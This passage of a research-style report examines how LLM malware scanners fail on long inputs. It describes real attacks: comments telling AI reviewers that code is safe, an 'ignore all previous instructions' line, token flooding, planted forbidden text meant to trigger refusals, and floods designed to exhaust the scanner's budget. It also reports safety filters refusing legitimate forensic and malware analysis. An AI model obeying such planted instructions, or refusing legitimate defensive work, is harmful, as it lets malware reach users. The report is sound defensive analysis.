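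These averages combine models whose detection rates moved in opposite directions. The model that detected 90% of the original scripts fell to 67% with 20 comments, while another rose from 65% to 91% with 1,000 comments. Both comparisons use the same 100 scripts, so a different mix of sizes can't explain the changes. Comments can evidently mislead some models, but Cloudflare's comment ratio is a poor predictor of when they will.

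### The same pattern in Python packages

A second experiment includes the benign samples that Cloudflare's lacked. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Enhanced Hierarchical Heterogeneous Graph Representation Learning for Malicious Python Package Detection*, compared several detectors on 2,134 malicious Python packages and on popular benign packages that they chose to match the malicious ones in size. Four of the detectors were language models that received a package's code and a prompt asking for a verdict. The two most accurate did much worse on the largest packages than on the smallest:

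| Model | Package size | Malicious packages flagged | Benign packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 1.57 KB or less | 97.8% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-70b | 700 KB or more | 17.3% | 36% |
| Qwen3-14b | 1.57 KB or less | 92.3% | 11% |
| Qwen3-14b | 700 KB or more | 35.5% | 1% |

The last column is calculated from the precision and recall in the paper. The group of smallest packages included 136 malicious ones, and the group of largest included 109. Among the largest packages, DeepSeek flagged benign ones twice as often as malicious ones, which is worse than chance. Qwen flagged packages of both kinds less often as size increased, which may partly reflect its threshold for flagging. Neither model is close to the current state of the art.

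Gao and colleagues also split the whole test set at 5 KB. DeepSeek detected 97.3% of the malicious packages below that size but only 43.2% of those above it. The 109 largest packages do not account for most of this decline, since excluding them would raise the second figure only to about 46%. A 5 KB package has little more than a thousand tokens and fits easily into a modern context window, but Gao and colleagues do not report how many of the larger packages also fit.

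Gao and colleagues attribute the decline mainly to truncation. Their scanner joined all of a package's Python files into one text and cut the text if it exceeded the window. However, it gave priority to two kinds of file where attackers often put malicious code, including setup.py, the installation script. Another detector in the comparison, a set of rules that PyPI has used, examines only setup.py. This detector caught 73% of the malicious packages in the largest group, compared with 10% in the smallest.

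That result makes it less likely that large malicious packages were harder to recognise in general, since the rules caught far more of them than the models did. If the scanner kept setup.py when it cut the text, many of the packages that the models missed must also have had suspicious code in the part the models received, and dilution would explain those misses better than truncation. The evidence is indirect, because the rules match risky operations such as starting another program, and the malicious code may sometimes have been elsewhere.

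### Long npm files that never reach the model

Cloudflare, like Gao and colleagues, cut long inputs and asked for a verdict on what remained. When a scanner skips long files instead, it is clearer why it missed something. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues measured the effect in the CASHEWS paper (September 2026) before applying their own tool for shortening files. Their 4,884 files come from packages published between January 2025 and July 2026. For the malicious half, they began with 7,262 packages confirmed as malicious by human reviewers or a public database, and kept those with the harmful code in a JavaScript file. They then removed duplicates from the same campaign so that no single attacker would dominate the results.

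They tested three models, each in a single-call scanner and in a multi-stage one based on SocketAI. The 512 files over 25,000 tokens make up about a tenth of the collection. The false-negative rates below count every unread malicious file as a miss:

| Scanner and model | Coverage, over 25,000 tokens | False negatives, over 25,000 tokens | False negatives, all files | False negatives, shorter files |
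|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single call, GPT-5 nano | 69.5% | 36.7% | 7.2% | 5% |
| Single call, GPT-5.6 Luna | 69.7% | 34.9% | 7.3% | 5% |
| Single call, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.7% | 34.3% | 11.5% | 10% |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5 nano | 69.1% | 30.1% | 10.5% | 9% |
| Multi-stage, GPT-5.6 Luna | 85.7% | 28.3% | 9.5% | 8% |
| Multi-stage, DeepSeek V4 Flash | 69.1% | 40.4% | 10.6% | 8% |

(The last column is the full set minus the long files.) The share of malicious files that the scanners missed was three to seven times as high for long files as for shorter ones. False alarms were rare even among the long files, where no scanner flagged more than 1.2% of the benign ones.

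Coverage over the full set was 96.7% to 98.5%, but nearly all the unread files were long. The single-call scanner with GPT-5 nano, for example, failed to read about 156 files, and all of them, allowing for rounding, had more than 25,000 tokens. A scanner can therefore have 97% coverage while leaving almost a third of its long files unread. Long malicious files are 7% of all malicious files but account for between a fifth and a third of the misses, depending on the scanner.

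Unread files do not explain every miss. In the multi-stage scanner, GPT-5 nano and DeepSeek V4 Flash both covered 69.1% of the long files, but their false-negative rates were 30.1% and 40.4%, a difference of about 17 malicious files. If both models received roughly the same files, DeepSeek must have read most of those 17 and classified them as benign.

The results for GPT-5.6 Luna hint at something similar. With this model, the multi-stage scanner read about 82 more long files than the single-call scanner but missed only 11 fewer malicious ones. Many of the additional files may have been benign, and the multi-stage scanner also uses different prompts, so the gain from better coverage alone is uncertain. The paper reports coverage only for malicious and benign files combined, so readers can't tell exactly how many misses came from files the model never saw.

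These results are consistent with Cloudflare's 100% detection between 100 and 500 KB, because the group of long npm files starts at 25,000 tokens (about 100 KB) and has no upper limit. About 160 of the 512 files have more than 250,000 tokens (roughly 1 MB), and most of the scanners failed to read about that many files. Over 100 KB, Cloudflare's models detected 51% of the scripts, while the npm scanners detected 60% to 72% of the malicious files. Cloudflare's lower figure is unsurprising because half of its scripts in that range were over 3 MB.

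### How published tests can hide the problem

If Cloudflare had left out the 46 scripts over 500 KB, it would have reported a detection rate of 96% instead of 67% with the same models and prompts. A researcher might leave those scripts out for ordinary reasons, such as to avoid the price of long requests or to give every model the same input.

Wyss and colleagues criticise earlier studies for ignoring long samples. They avoided much of the problem themselves by showing the model only the new code in each package update. Only 1.5% of these inputs exceeded the context window, compared with more than one in six whole packages. GPT-4o detected all 209 malicious samples in their test. They then ran the scanner for almost three months on 29,880 live updates to popular packages, but left out the 2.6% (nearly 800) that were still too long, because splitting them into many pieces would have been expensive.

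Leaving out 2.6% barely affects an estimate of how the scanner handles ordinary updates. The estimate is much less useful for attacks, because an attacker who controls the update can make it long enough to be excluded. Wyss and colleagues also found that length could matter below the limit, which the perfect score on historical samples had not shown. When they spread the statements of two known attacks through updates that almost filled the window, GPT-4-Turbo and Gemini 2.0 Flash missed both attacks, though GPT-4o still caught them.

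Selection by length can be much more severe. In *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages*, Ryan, Khalil and colleagues (2026) started with 9,127 benign packages. These averaged 134,148 lines of code, but a few enormous packages raised the average, and the median was only 288. The researchers kept the 3,700 shortest packages with at least 20 lines, both to match the malicious packages, which had a median of 36 lines, and to fit the models' context windows. The longest package they kept had 260 lines, so they excluded more than half of the original collection.

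They then drew a sample of 103 packages, 10 of them malicious, and gave the models one file from each. GPT-4.1 achieved an average F1 score of 0.99. That score may be accurate for short files, but the test included no long files and only 10 malicious ones. The authors list the restriction to small benign packages as a limitation.

The selection also affects Ryan and colleagues' advice to practitioners that wider windows do not improve performance. They found no reliable link between the size of a model's window and its ability to name the malicious behaviours in a package, but they tested this on the 370 malicious packages, most of them very short. Nearly all the models had windows of more than 100,000 tokens, so a wider window could add little. The average F1 score for naming behaviours still fell with length, from 0.47 for packages of up to 33 lines to 0.38 for those with more than 34.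 Longer packages contained more behaviours to name, which may explain part of the decline.

Truncation is harder for readers to notice than exclusion because it doesn't reduce the sample size. Evertz and colleagues found definite or probable truncation in 24 papers, only 10 of which discussed it. Eight of the 15 vulnerability-detection papers in their review used at least one model with a context window of 512 tokens or less.

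Evertz and colleagues found that an average of 49% of vulnerable functions across three public datasets exceed a 512-token window, though pooling the counts in their table gives 50.5%. The share ranges from 42% in Devign to 65% in PrimeVul, so two papers that use the same model could lose very different amounts of code. In one real vulnerability, CVE-2014-2669, the line that causes the error comes after the first 512 tokens, so a model with that window would receive a function labelled "vulnerable" without the line that makes it so.

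Cutting the input can make a model's score too low or too high. If the flaw is in the part that was cut, a model that correctly finds nothing wrong in the rest is marked wrong. A model can also score well without finding the flaw by learning to guess the label from harmless features of the visible part, such as its style or the project it comes from. Evertz and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers state the window size, count how many inputs exceed it and assess the effect on the results.

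## Have attackers padded malware to defeat these scanners?

Attackers have been trying to defeat LLM scanners since at least 2025, mostly with short messages addressed to the model. The clearest known attempt to do so with a large amount of text is an npm package that Socket reported in June 2026, whose main file repeats one sentence tens of thousands of times. Reports of unusually long malware do not show that its length got it past a scanner a company was relying on, although Cloudflare's tests suggest that this could happen.

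### Padding against antivirus tools

MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques, lists padding malware with junk data as "binary padding". Many antivirus tools skip files above a certain size to save time, and some online scanning services do not accept them. Padding also changes a file's hash, a short fingerprint that defenders use to recognise malware they have seen before.

In March 2023, the security company Trend Micro reported that the operators of Emotet, malware that spreads by email, were padding both their Word documents and the program those documents downloaded. The padding brought each file to more than 500 MB. It was mostly zeros, which compress so well that the operators could still email the documents in small ZIP attachments.

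An attacker needs far less padding against a language model. At about four characters per token, a 200,000-token window holds 800 KB of code and a 1-million-token window holds 4 MB, less than a hundredth of the size of the Emotet files. The attacker's motive is also harder to judge at this size, because a 4 MB JavaScript file may just be a bundle, while a 500 MB Word document full of zeros is clearly deliberate.

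### Early messages to AI reviewers

The first malware known to address language models did so in a comment of only two lines. Fetterman (2026), in *Ignore all instructions and read this blog*, an article for Cisco's threat research group Talos, traces the practice to FRUITSHELL, a script from early 2025 that gives an attacker remote control of a computer. The comment, at the top of the script, told AI tools that they did not need to analyse the file because it only generated prime numbers. The script contains no code that does this. Over the next 15 months, Talos found the same comment, word for word, in nine other scripts by at least four actors.

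Check Point Research's *In the Wild* (2025) describes a malware sample from June 2025 that contained an instruction to ignore all previous instructions. The sample looked like an isolated component or an experiment. The instruction failed against some of the models the researchers tried, and they could only speculate about why the malware's author had included it.

Koi Security found another message in eslint-plugin-unicorn-ts-2, an npm package that poses as a version of a popular plugin for checking code. The message, which the program never uses, assures the reader that the code is legitimate and tested. According to The Hacker News (2025), a user uploaded the package in February 2024, and it was still available in December 2025 after 18,988 downloads. The package may have stayed up because nobody with the power to remove it had looked at it, so its continued availability is not evidence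 that the message worked.

These messages are far too short to fill a context window, but they show that some malware authors already expected language models to read their code more than a year before the first reports of long malware aimed at these models.

### The Workers script with thousands of notices

The script that prompted Cloudflare's experiment appeared in March 2026. Cloudflare had noticed a surge in Workers scripts that relayed VPN and proxy traffic, and one of them contained thousands of lines of repeated notices to "AI code reviewers and automated audit systems". According to each notice, the file was part of a legitimate private project and did not make malicious network requests or use obfuscation. Parts of the notice were in Spanish, Croatian, Estonian, Lithuanian and Latvian. Some of the labels introducing these languages were in French and others in English, so the author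 may have pasted the text together from machine translations.

The notices make clear whom the author wanted to influence, but not why the author repeated them. Perhaps the author thought repetition would make the claim more convincing, or wanted a copy to reach the model even if the scanner read only a fragment of the file. The author may also have wanted to fill the context window. The notice that Cloudflare printed averages about 90 characters a line. At that length, 2,000 lines would take up 180 KB and 9,000 lines 810 KB. The smallest window in Cloudflare's later tests held 376 KB, so the notices might or might not have filled it.

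Cloudflare flagged the script during routine analysis and does not report that an automated reviewer had passed it first. In the company's tests, five of the seven models flagged malicious scripts more often with 1,000 added English comments than with none, which suggests that so much repetition does not hide malware well. At that volume, however, some of the flagship models returned garbled text or refusals instead of replies in the required format. If a scanner blocks code only when it receives a properly formatted verdict, such a response could let malware through even though the model had not judged it safe.

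### Two npm packages from June 2026

A compromised release of the npm package ai-sdk-ollama, also from June 2026, contained a 4.5 MB file with an array of 1,338,787 numbers. Even at one token per number, the array would overflow a 1-million-token window.

The numbers may well be encoded malware, though. If the array takes up nearly all of the file, each number takes about 3.4 characters, including the comma after it. That would fit a list of two- and three-digit codes that each stand for one character of a hidden program. *The malware that wants your AI scanner to look away* (Cohen, 2026), by a researcher at the security company JFrog, describes a similar layout in packages from the Shai-Hulud attacks, with a large encoded block that the program decodes and executes when it runs. Encoding a program as a list of numbers more than triples its length, whether or not the attacker intends to fill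 a context window.

If that reading is right, the array is obfuscation and not padding, because the attack would not work without it. The array could still keep other code from reaching the model. But a scanner has a good chance of catching the malware if it receives the line that decodes and runs the array, since Cohen says models are good at flagging such a line even when they can't decode the array.

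The package Socket describes is a much clearer case. Socket calls the technique "token flooding" combined with prompt injection. According to Plushcap's *June 2026 Summaries* (2026), a digest of company blogs, the package's massive index.js file contains fake instructions meant to override the scanner's own, text likely to trigger a model's safety rules, repetitive comments and obfuscated code. *GuardBreaker*, a September 2026 article from the antivirus company ESET, adds that the file repeats "You're absolutely right!" tens of thousands of times before the malicious script.

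The sentence takes about five tokens, so 20,000 repetitions would come to roughly 100,000 tokens and 90,000 repetitions to 450,000. The larger total could overflow a 200,000-token window but not one of 1 million. Because the repeated sentence comes before the script, a scanner that keeps only the start of a long file might send the model none of the script, while one that keeps the end would probably include it.

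Neither bundling nor obfuscation would produce a file like this, and the repeated text does nothing for the program, so the author almost certainly wrote it with language models in mind. Whether the author wanted to steal anything is less certain. According to Plushcap's summary, Socket calls the package a potential test case for AI scanners and suggests that it may be closer to trolling or to protestware, software altered by its author to make a point. The repeated sentence fits that view, because chatbots are notorious for flattering users with it. Socket found the package, but it is unknown whether another scanner had already cleared it as safe.

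### Text that makes a model refuse

Other attackers in 2026 tried to stop the scan with a small amount of text that a model would refuse to process. In the Hades attacks on PyPI, part of the same broad campaign as Shai-Hulud, the attackers put fake system instructions and forbidden subject matter ahead of the malicious code. UAC-0099, a Russia-aligned group, used a similar trick, which ESET calls GuardBreaker, in a script deployed against a target in Ukraine. The group added a comment asking for help building a nuclear weapon, apparently so that a scanner's model would refuse to continue before it reached the code that downloads further malware. Padding has to be long enough to push code out of the context window or distract the model from it, but a few lines can be enough to trigger a refusal, even in a short file, and a larger window does not prevent this. Cohen points out that some safety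 filters check the whole input at once, so the trigger's position may not matter either.

The evidence that refusals can stop an analysis is stronger than the evidence for padding in any known case. Cohen gave several models the same Shai-Hulud file, which opened with text resembling classified documents about weapons. Claude's safety filter blocked the analysis in the chatbot, through the API and in the coding agent Claude Code. Gemini caught the malware in its chatbot, but its filter blocked the response through the API. ChatGPT, DeepSeek and a locally run copy of Qwen read the whole file and reported both the planted text and the obfuscated code.

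The blocked models in Cohen's tests had already started to mention the suspicious code when the filter replaced their partial answers with a refusal. Cohen was testing general-purpose models in particular configurations, not commercial scanners. A refusal lets malware through only if the scanner treats the lack of an answer as a clean result. Schneier (2026), in *Embedding Forbidden Text in Spyware to Discourage AI Analysis*, quotes an analysis according to which the trick works only against weak systems that rely on a language model first. Pattern matching and other conventional checks still detect the malware.

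A refusal is also weak evidence that an attacker planned it, because material from a real attack can evidently be enough to trigger a model's safety filters. Cisco Talos reports that in July 2026 the main cloud-hosted model used by Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, refused to analyse forensic data during a breach. Talos gives this as an example of safety filters obstructing legitimate defensive work.

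### What the Talos survey counted

Fetterman's October 2026 article surveys 84 malware samples that Talos collected between January 2025 and July 2026. The samples belong to four families, which Talos calls FRUITSHELL, PLOTSAFE, HOLLOWCLAD and MANTLEMAZE. Their most effective technique steered the result in the attacker's favour in about 35% of test runs.

The survey is sometimes relevant to padding but can't measure how common it is, because Talos includes a sample in this class only if it contains natural-language instructions meant to influence automated analysis. All 84 samples met that criterion, and length played no part in their selection. A file padded only with library code would be excluded, however large it was.

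The 35% describes the most successful instructions, not padding, and even those instructions failed in about two-thirds of the runs. An attacker might accept those odds, since adding a comment takes almost no effort and does not affect how the malware runs. But the comment can expose the malware. Fetterman notes that instructions to a model have to be in plain text, so defenders can always search for them. Padding made of ordinary library code contains no such text.

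This difference probably skews the public record. Talos looks for natural-language messages, and Koi Security's detection was triggered by one. An investigator who finds malware in a large bundle has no such message to quote, and may report the password theft without asking why the file was so long. The small number of known padding cases could mean that few attackers use padding, or that researchers seldom recognise it.

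### How much of it is deliberate?

Most large malicious files have an innocent explanation for their size. The large Workers scripts in Cloudflare's experiment contained ordinary libraries, such as those for building web pages with React or using the TON blockchain. Cloudflare concludes that attackers no longer need to convince a model that their code is safe, because they can make the malicious part too small for it to find. Attackers could do this, but that does not show that the customers who wrote those scripts bundled the libraries to hide malicious code. Most would have needed the libraries anyway if their programs used them.

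Among the npm files that Noirot Ferrand and colleagues collected, which cover almost the same period as the Talos survey, long files were only about half as common in malware as in legitimate software. If attackers routinely padded their code past the limits of LLM scanners, long files should be more common in malware. The comparison is only a rough check on how widespread padding is.

That is decent evidence against routine padding, but the collection contains only malware that somebody had already identified. If padding works, the files in which it worked best are the least likely to be there, and some could be among the files labelled benign. The true share of long files among malicious ones may therefore be higher than the collection suggests, and nobody can calculate how much higher from the identified files alone.

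Even deliberate padding may not be aimed at a language model. A very long file also discourages human reviewers, and attackers were inflating malware to get past antivirus tools before LLM scanners existed. A file's size alone can't distinguish these motives. The Workers script and Socket's package are more convincing than ai-sdk-ollama because they contain text addressed to an AI reviewer. In the Workers script, however, this text proves only that the author wanted to influence a model, and the repetition might have had another purpose.

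Attackers can also hide code from a scanner without padding. According to Tom's Hardware, some instances of the Hades malware put the code that starts the attack and the code that does the harm in separate packages that people commonly install together. A scanner that examines one package at a time would never process the whole attack at once, even with an unlimited context window.

More deliberate attempts seem likely. Udinmwen (2026), in *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage*, quotes a warning that "threat actors are beginning to probe AI-based code systems". UAC-0099 had already written malware that checks whether a victim's computer is running well-known analysis tools, according to ESET, so adding a trap for language models was a small step for the group. Cloudflare publicly reported in April 2026 that large files defeat models more reliably than reassuring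 comments do. Socket reported the flooded package less than two months later, though nothing shows that the package's author had read Cloudflare's report.

Investigators could look for stronger signs of intent than a large file. If a compromised release adds a big library that the program never calls, the attacker had no functional reason to include it, although build tools sometimes leave unused code in a bundle by mistake. Stronger evidence would be successive versions of the same malware that grew while the harmful code stayed the same, especially if the growth began after a scanner caught an earlier version. Messages in which attackers discuss a scanner's size limit would be stronger still.

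## Can oversized input use up a scanner's time and money?

An attacker can slow or stop an LLM scanner with a denial-of-service attack, giving it more work than it has the time or budget to finish. The attack succeeds if the verdict comes late, the scan ends early, or the team switches the scanner off, even if the model would have recognised the malware. When the aim is to run up the victim's bill, security researchers call it "denial of wallet".

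A late verdict from a package scanner can be as bad as a wrong one, because the installation scripts may already have run. If a pull request scanner holds up every change for half an hour, the team may make the check optional, and the attacker's next change can go through unscanned.

Oversized input can use up other resources besides money. Model providers limit how many requests and tokens a customer can send per minute, so a few huge files can use up the quota for hundreds of ordinary ones. Each scan usually has a time limit as well. When an agent opens a large file, the file takes up space in its context window and leaves less room for the rest of the investigation. If the scanner passes unfinished scans to human analysts, those scans use up the analysts' time too. At 15 minutes each, 1,150 packages would take one analyst about seven working weeks.

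### What would a flood of long files cost?

GPT-5.6 Luna costs $0.20 per million input tokens, according to Noirot Ferrand and colleagues. At that price, a 5,000-token file costs a tenth of a cent to read and a million-token file costs 20 cents. A scanner whose context window is too small for the longer file could send it in pieces for about the same price, plus the cost of repeating its instructions with each piece.

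For a flood of packages, the Shai-Hulud attacks give a realistic scale. The first wave reached more than 1,150 packages and the second reached 796. Suppose an attacker put one long file in each of 1,150 packages:

| What the scanner reads | One pass | Three passes |
|---|---|---|
| One file of 5,000 tokens | $0.001 | $0.003 |
| One file of 1 million tokens | $0.20 | $0.60 |
| 1,150 files of 5,000 tokens | $1.15 | $3.45 |
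| 1,150 files of 1 million tokens | $230 | $690 |
| 100,000 files of 1 million tokens | $20,000 | $60,000 |

The attacker pays much less than the scanner's operator. npm does not charge for publishing public packages, and 1,150 files of 4 MB add up to only 4.6 GB of uploads. The main expense is getting enough accounts or breaking into existing ones.

Even so, $230 would be a small expense for a large scanning company. Socket scanned 17 million package versions in an average quarter. If each had one 5,000-token file, reading them all once would cost $17,000 at Luna's price. To double that cost, an attacker would need 85,000 files of a million tokens each every quarter.

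The same flood could do more damage by delaying scans. Under these assumptions, the scanner normally reads about 930 million tokens a day, and the 1,150 long files add 1.15 billion. Suppose its quota is twice its normal traffic and it handles packages in order of arrival. A package published just after the flood would wait nearly 15 hours, and the scanner would need about 30 hours to catch up. The attacker could publish ordinary malware without padding it, and it would go unscanned while it waited in the queue.

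The cost matters more to a team that uses an expensive model. *OverThink* (Kumar, Roh and colleagues, 2025, since updated) lists GPT-5.5 Pro at $60 per million input tokens. At that rate, one pass over the 1,150 long files would cost $69,000.

In Noirot Ferrand and colleagues' tests, most of the single-call scanner's cost with GPT-5.6 Luna came from long files. The bill for all 4,884 files was $8.73, and the tenth of them that had more than 25,000 tokens accounted for $6.26. The roughly 155 files that the scanner could not read added nothing to the bill. When the researchers sent excerpts from the files that were still too long after shortening, the bill for the long files rose to $12.07. Covering more of the long files therefore increases how much an attacker can make the defender spend.

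Three passes may cost more than three times as much as one. On the long files, the multi-stage scanner cost three to eight times as much as the single-call one, depending on the model, partly because the provider also charges for the reports passed between stages. The largest ratio was for Luna, partly because the multi-stage scanner read more of the files. Some providers charge a higher rate per token once an input passes a certain length. Noirot Ferrand and colleagues left Luna's higher rate out of their calculations, so the real bills for long files could be larger.

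### Short files that make a model work longer

A short file can be expensive to scan, and a limit on file size would not prevent this. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and providers charge for these as output, which costs six times as much as input on GPT-5.6 Luna. *ReasoningBomb* (2026) presents short prompts that made ten models write an average of 17,000 to 19,000 tokens, more than six times as many as ordinary questions did. At Luna's output price, 18,759 tokens cost about 2.3 cents, as much as reading a file of 113,000 tokens.

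Those prompts went directly to the model, whereas a scanner's model receives an attacker's text inside a file, along with instructions to do something else. Kumar and colleagues tested that situation more closely. They planted unrelated puzzles in material that coding agents read while writing software. The agents solved the puzzles along the way, and the programs they wrote still passed every test. These are the results for puzzles planted in code files:

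| Agent and model | Reasoning tokens, clean | Reasoning tokens, planted puzzle | Other output, clean | Other output, planted puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Codex, GPT-5.4 | 186 | 752 | 2,657 | 7,471 |
| Claude Code, Sonnet 4.5 | 225 | 253 | 2,495 | 5,314 |
| OpenCode, Kimi K2.6 | 722 | 7,269 | 182 | 1,398 |

Claude Code's reasoning barely increased, but its other output doubled, partly because agents wrote extra files to solve the puzzles. A scanner that takes only two numbers from its model gives it no way to create files, so it would probably avoid that part of the increase.

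The attack is hard to notice because the model still answers correctly, and the only symptom is a larger bill or a slower reply. Three commercial and open-source filters for prompt injection did not flag the planted text. Newer models were not more resistant. In a test with factual questions, Claude Fable 5 wrote about 3,900 reasoning tokens under attack, compared with 1,710 for Claude 3.7. However, none of these experiments used a malware scanner, and a model looking for suspicious code might treat an unrelated puzzle as a warning sign.

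### Why agents can pay for the same text many times

An agent makes a series of calls to the model, and each call usually includes everything the agent has read so far. A large file that it opens early therefore adds to the cost of every later step. Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Persistent Billable State*, give a formula for the total. If the starting prompt has *P* tokens and each call to a tool adds *T* tokens, then *N* calls to the model use

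*N* × *P* + *N*(*N* − 1)/2 × *T*

input tokens. With a 5,000-token prompt and 10,000 tokens from each file, 20 calls use 2 million tokens, although the files contain only 190,000. Doubling the number of calls to 40 raises the total to 8 million. A limit on the number of steps, such as the one in LLMVD.js, keeps *N* from growing without end but does nothing about *T*.

The bill grows more slowly than the number of input tokens because many providers discount text they have recently processed. With these discounts included, Zhang and colleagues found that keeping the full history raised the average cost of a session by 21% to 36%. Their most extreme session used 14,293 times as many input tokens as its first call, but the most expensive attack session cost only $3.40, compared with 2.5 cents for the most expensive harmless one.

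Deleting an agent's history saves money but can make the agent fail its task. On 12 tasks that depended on earlier results, agents completed 10 or 11 when the software compressed the history, but only 2 when the software deleted it. A scanning agent would face the same problem if it discarded the file that defines a function before reaching the file that calls it.

Zhou, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Max Tokens*, report an even larger multiple. They altered an outside tool so that it made an agent go through a long series of wordy calls before giving it the right result. In the most extreme case, the average output rose from 87 tokens to 57,255, or 658 times as much, which costs only about 7 cents at Luna's price. The attack also filled 35% to 74% of the graphics-card memory that holds text in progress, which would leave a company running its own model with less memory for other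 scans. But the tool had to respond to each call, and a package that a scanner only reads can't do that, so the result applies mainly to agents that run the code or contact services the attacker controls.

### Paying more for failures than for answers

A hard input can cost more when the model fails than when it succeeds, because a failing model may keep trying. Elastic Security Labs' *The Cost of Understanding* describes tests from April 2026 in which Claude Opus 4.6 tried to recover a password from compiled programs, nearly all of them obfuscated. It solved 8 of 20 tasks, at an average cost of $2.39 for a success and $4.83 for a failure. At those averages, about three-quarters of the money was spent on failures. The eight successes in Elastic's list of results average only about $2.03, so the gap between the cost of a success and a failure may be slightly wider. The failures would have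 cost more if a second copy of the model, which supervised the work, hadn't stopped ten of the twelve failed runs when they seemed stuck.

Elastic then applied stronger obfuscation to six programs that the model had solved. The model solved them again, but for one program the cost rose from $1.47 to $6.60 and the time from 8 minutes to 35. A scanner with a limit of $5 or 30 minutes would have stopped before reaching the correct answer for that program.

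Reverse engineering is much more demanding than routine scanning, which only has to decide whether a program looks malicious. The obfuscation itself may be enough to make a program suspicious. Even the unobfuscated program cost 43 cents to analyse, over 400 times the price of reading a 5,000-token file with GPT-5.6 Luna. Elastic's figures are more relevant to the analysts and specialised automated tools that investigate files a scanner has flagged.

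### When the answer is unusable

Sometimes the model finishes but the scanner can't use its reply. In Cloudflare's experiment, the garbled text and refusals came from two of the three flagship models, in tests with 1,000 or more added comments. Those models' detection rates had appeared to improve at that volume, from 67% to 76% for one and from 62% to 75% for the other. Cloudflare excluded malformed replies from at least some of its results and did not publish how many there were. If it excluded them here too, the rates overstate how often a scanner would have received a usable warning. For example, if one reply in ten was malformed, the 76% rate would fall to about 68%.

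The cause is also uncertain. The comments made the scripts longer and repeated the same claims about safety hundreds of times, and either the length or the repetition could have disrupted the replies. Cloudflare did not test the same amount of neutral text.

Repairing a bad reply also costs money. *RealVuln* (2026), a benchmark for vulnerability scanners, uses GPT-5 to try to fix replies with errors such as a stray comma, and discards only those it can't fix. This repair is fairly cheap because GPT-5 needs only the reply. A refusal contains nothing to repair, so the scanner has to send the whole file again. Three retries would raise the cost of a million-token file from 20 cents to 80 cents, and the model might refuse each time.

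### Has this happened to a real scanner?

No company appears to have publicly reported an outage of a production LLM scanner caused by oversized input. Cloudflare's malformed replies came from an experiment, and the studies of overspending used test systems. The lack of reports is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen. A company has little reason to announce that its scanner couldn't keep up, and a flood of long files may look like ordinary heavy traffic.

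OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance, describes the broader risk in *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, which covers floods of input, requests that overflow the context window and denial of wallet. The entry ranked tenth on OWASP's 2025 list of risks for LLM applications and rose to sixth in the 2026 edition, according to Real Python's *OWASP LLM Top 10*. Its references include an incident at Sourcegraph, a code-search company, that involved manipulated usage limits and a denial-of-service attack rather than long files overwhelming a scanner.

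### How a spending cap can let malware through

OWASP recommends timeouts, as well as limits on input size, requests from each source and the number of queued tasks. A chatbot can refuse a message that is too long. But if a scanner lets through the files it refuses to scan, an attacker can bypass it by making a file exceed the size limit.

A daily spending cap is especially risky if all packages share it. The scanner in the earlier example would normally spend about $187 a day. With a cap of $300, about 565 files of a million tokens each would use up the remaining $113, and the scanner would stop reading packages of any size until the next day. An attacker could then publish a short malicious package without disguising it.

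Limiting how much of each file the scanner reads makes the shared budget harder to exhaust. With a cap of 200,000 tokens per file, the scanner spends at most 4 cents on each, so an attacker needs about 2,800 files instead of 565. But a lower cap also lets an attacker push code past the cutoff with less padding. Elastic lists both budget caps and context windows among the weaknesses that obfuscation can exploit.

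Limits for each publisher help when the flood comes from a few accounts. They are less useful against an attack like Shai-Hulud, which spreads through packages belonging to many legitimate developers. A scanner can also reserve part of its quota for short files and put long ones in a separate queue. The long files may then wait for days during an attack, but the scanner can keep checking the short ones.

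*Bounded Autonomy* (Chen, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tested a stricter budget on agents doing customer-service tasks. Before each call, the system sets aside the most that the call could use, and afterwards it returns whatever is left over. Retries draw on a separate fixed pool, so an attacker can't get a new budget by making the agent fail. Without these limits, a single 512 KiB tool result raised average use from about 179,000 tokens to 913,000. With the limits, average use stayed between 201,000 and 219,000 tokens for oversized results of every size tested, and the success rate was at most 6 percentage points lower.

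The budget reduced task completion more when the attacker kept adding material. With up to four insertions of 128 KiB per task, the limited agent used 213,000 tokens and completed 43% of its tasks, while the unlimited agent used 275,000 and completed 57%. In a scanner, the unfinished tasks would include scans of the packages that an attacker had padded to use up tokens.

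## Does splitting code into chunks solve the problem?

Chunking solves part of the problem, because it can send the model all of a long input in requests short enough to read well. But every extra request adds a chance of a false alarm, and the model may never see two related pieces of code together.

Datadog, a monitoring and security software company, uses chunking in BewAIre, an LLM scanner that looks for malicious changes in the nearly 10,000 pull requests the company's programmers create each week. Lamb, Hamsen and colleagues say in *Detecting malicious pull requests at scale with LLMs* that early versions judged small code samples accurately but did worse on large changes, such as big dependency upgrades, which attackers are known to use as cover.

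### How BewAIre splits a change

BewAIre reads a diff, the text that lists the lines a pull request adds and removes. It works as follows:

1. If the diff is short enough for one request, the model classifies it as benign or malicious and gives a reason.
2. If the diff is too long, the scanner cuts it in two. It prefers to cut just before the next file begins. Failing that, it cuts at the previous line break, and as a last resort in the middle of the text.
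3. The scanner treats each part the same way, until every piece is short enough or it reaches a limit on the depth of splitting or the number of pieces.
4. The model judges the pieces one after another.
5. The scanner keeps the most severe verdict and joins the reasons together. If six pieces are benign and one is malicious, the whole change counts as malicious.

Suppose a request can hold 100,000 tokens and the scanner searches forward from the middle of the text for a boundary. (Datadog has not published either detail.) A diff contains three files of 70,000, 170,000 and 60,000 tokens. The middle falls inside the second file, so the scanner cuts where the third file begins, at token 240,000. The third file now fits. The other part is still too long and has no file boundary after its middle, so the scanner cuts it at a line break near token 120,000. Both halves are still too long, so the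 scanner cuts one where the second file begins, at token 70,000, and the other at a line break near token 180,000. The model receives five pieces, and three of them are parts of the second file, which the scanner may have cut in the middle of a function.

Lamb and colleagues report a false-positive rate of 0.03%, accuracy above 99.3% and balanced accuracy above 93.5%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of malicious changes that the scanner flags and the share of benign changes that it passes. If the scanner passes 99.97% of benign changes, a balanced accuracy of 93.5% means it flags only about 87% of malicious ones. But the figures may come from different data, because the accuracy test used hundreds of pull requests, and a single false alarm among 999 benign changes would give a false-positive rate of 0.1%, higher than the reported 0.03%.

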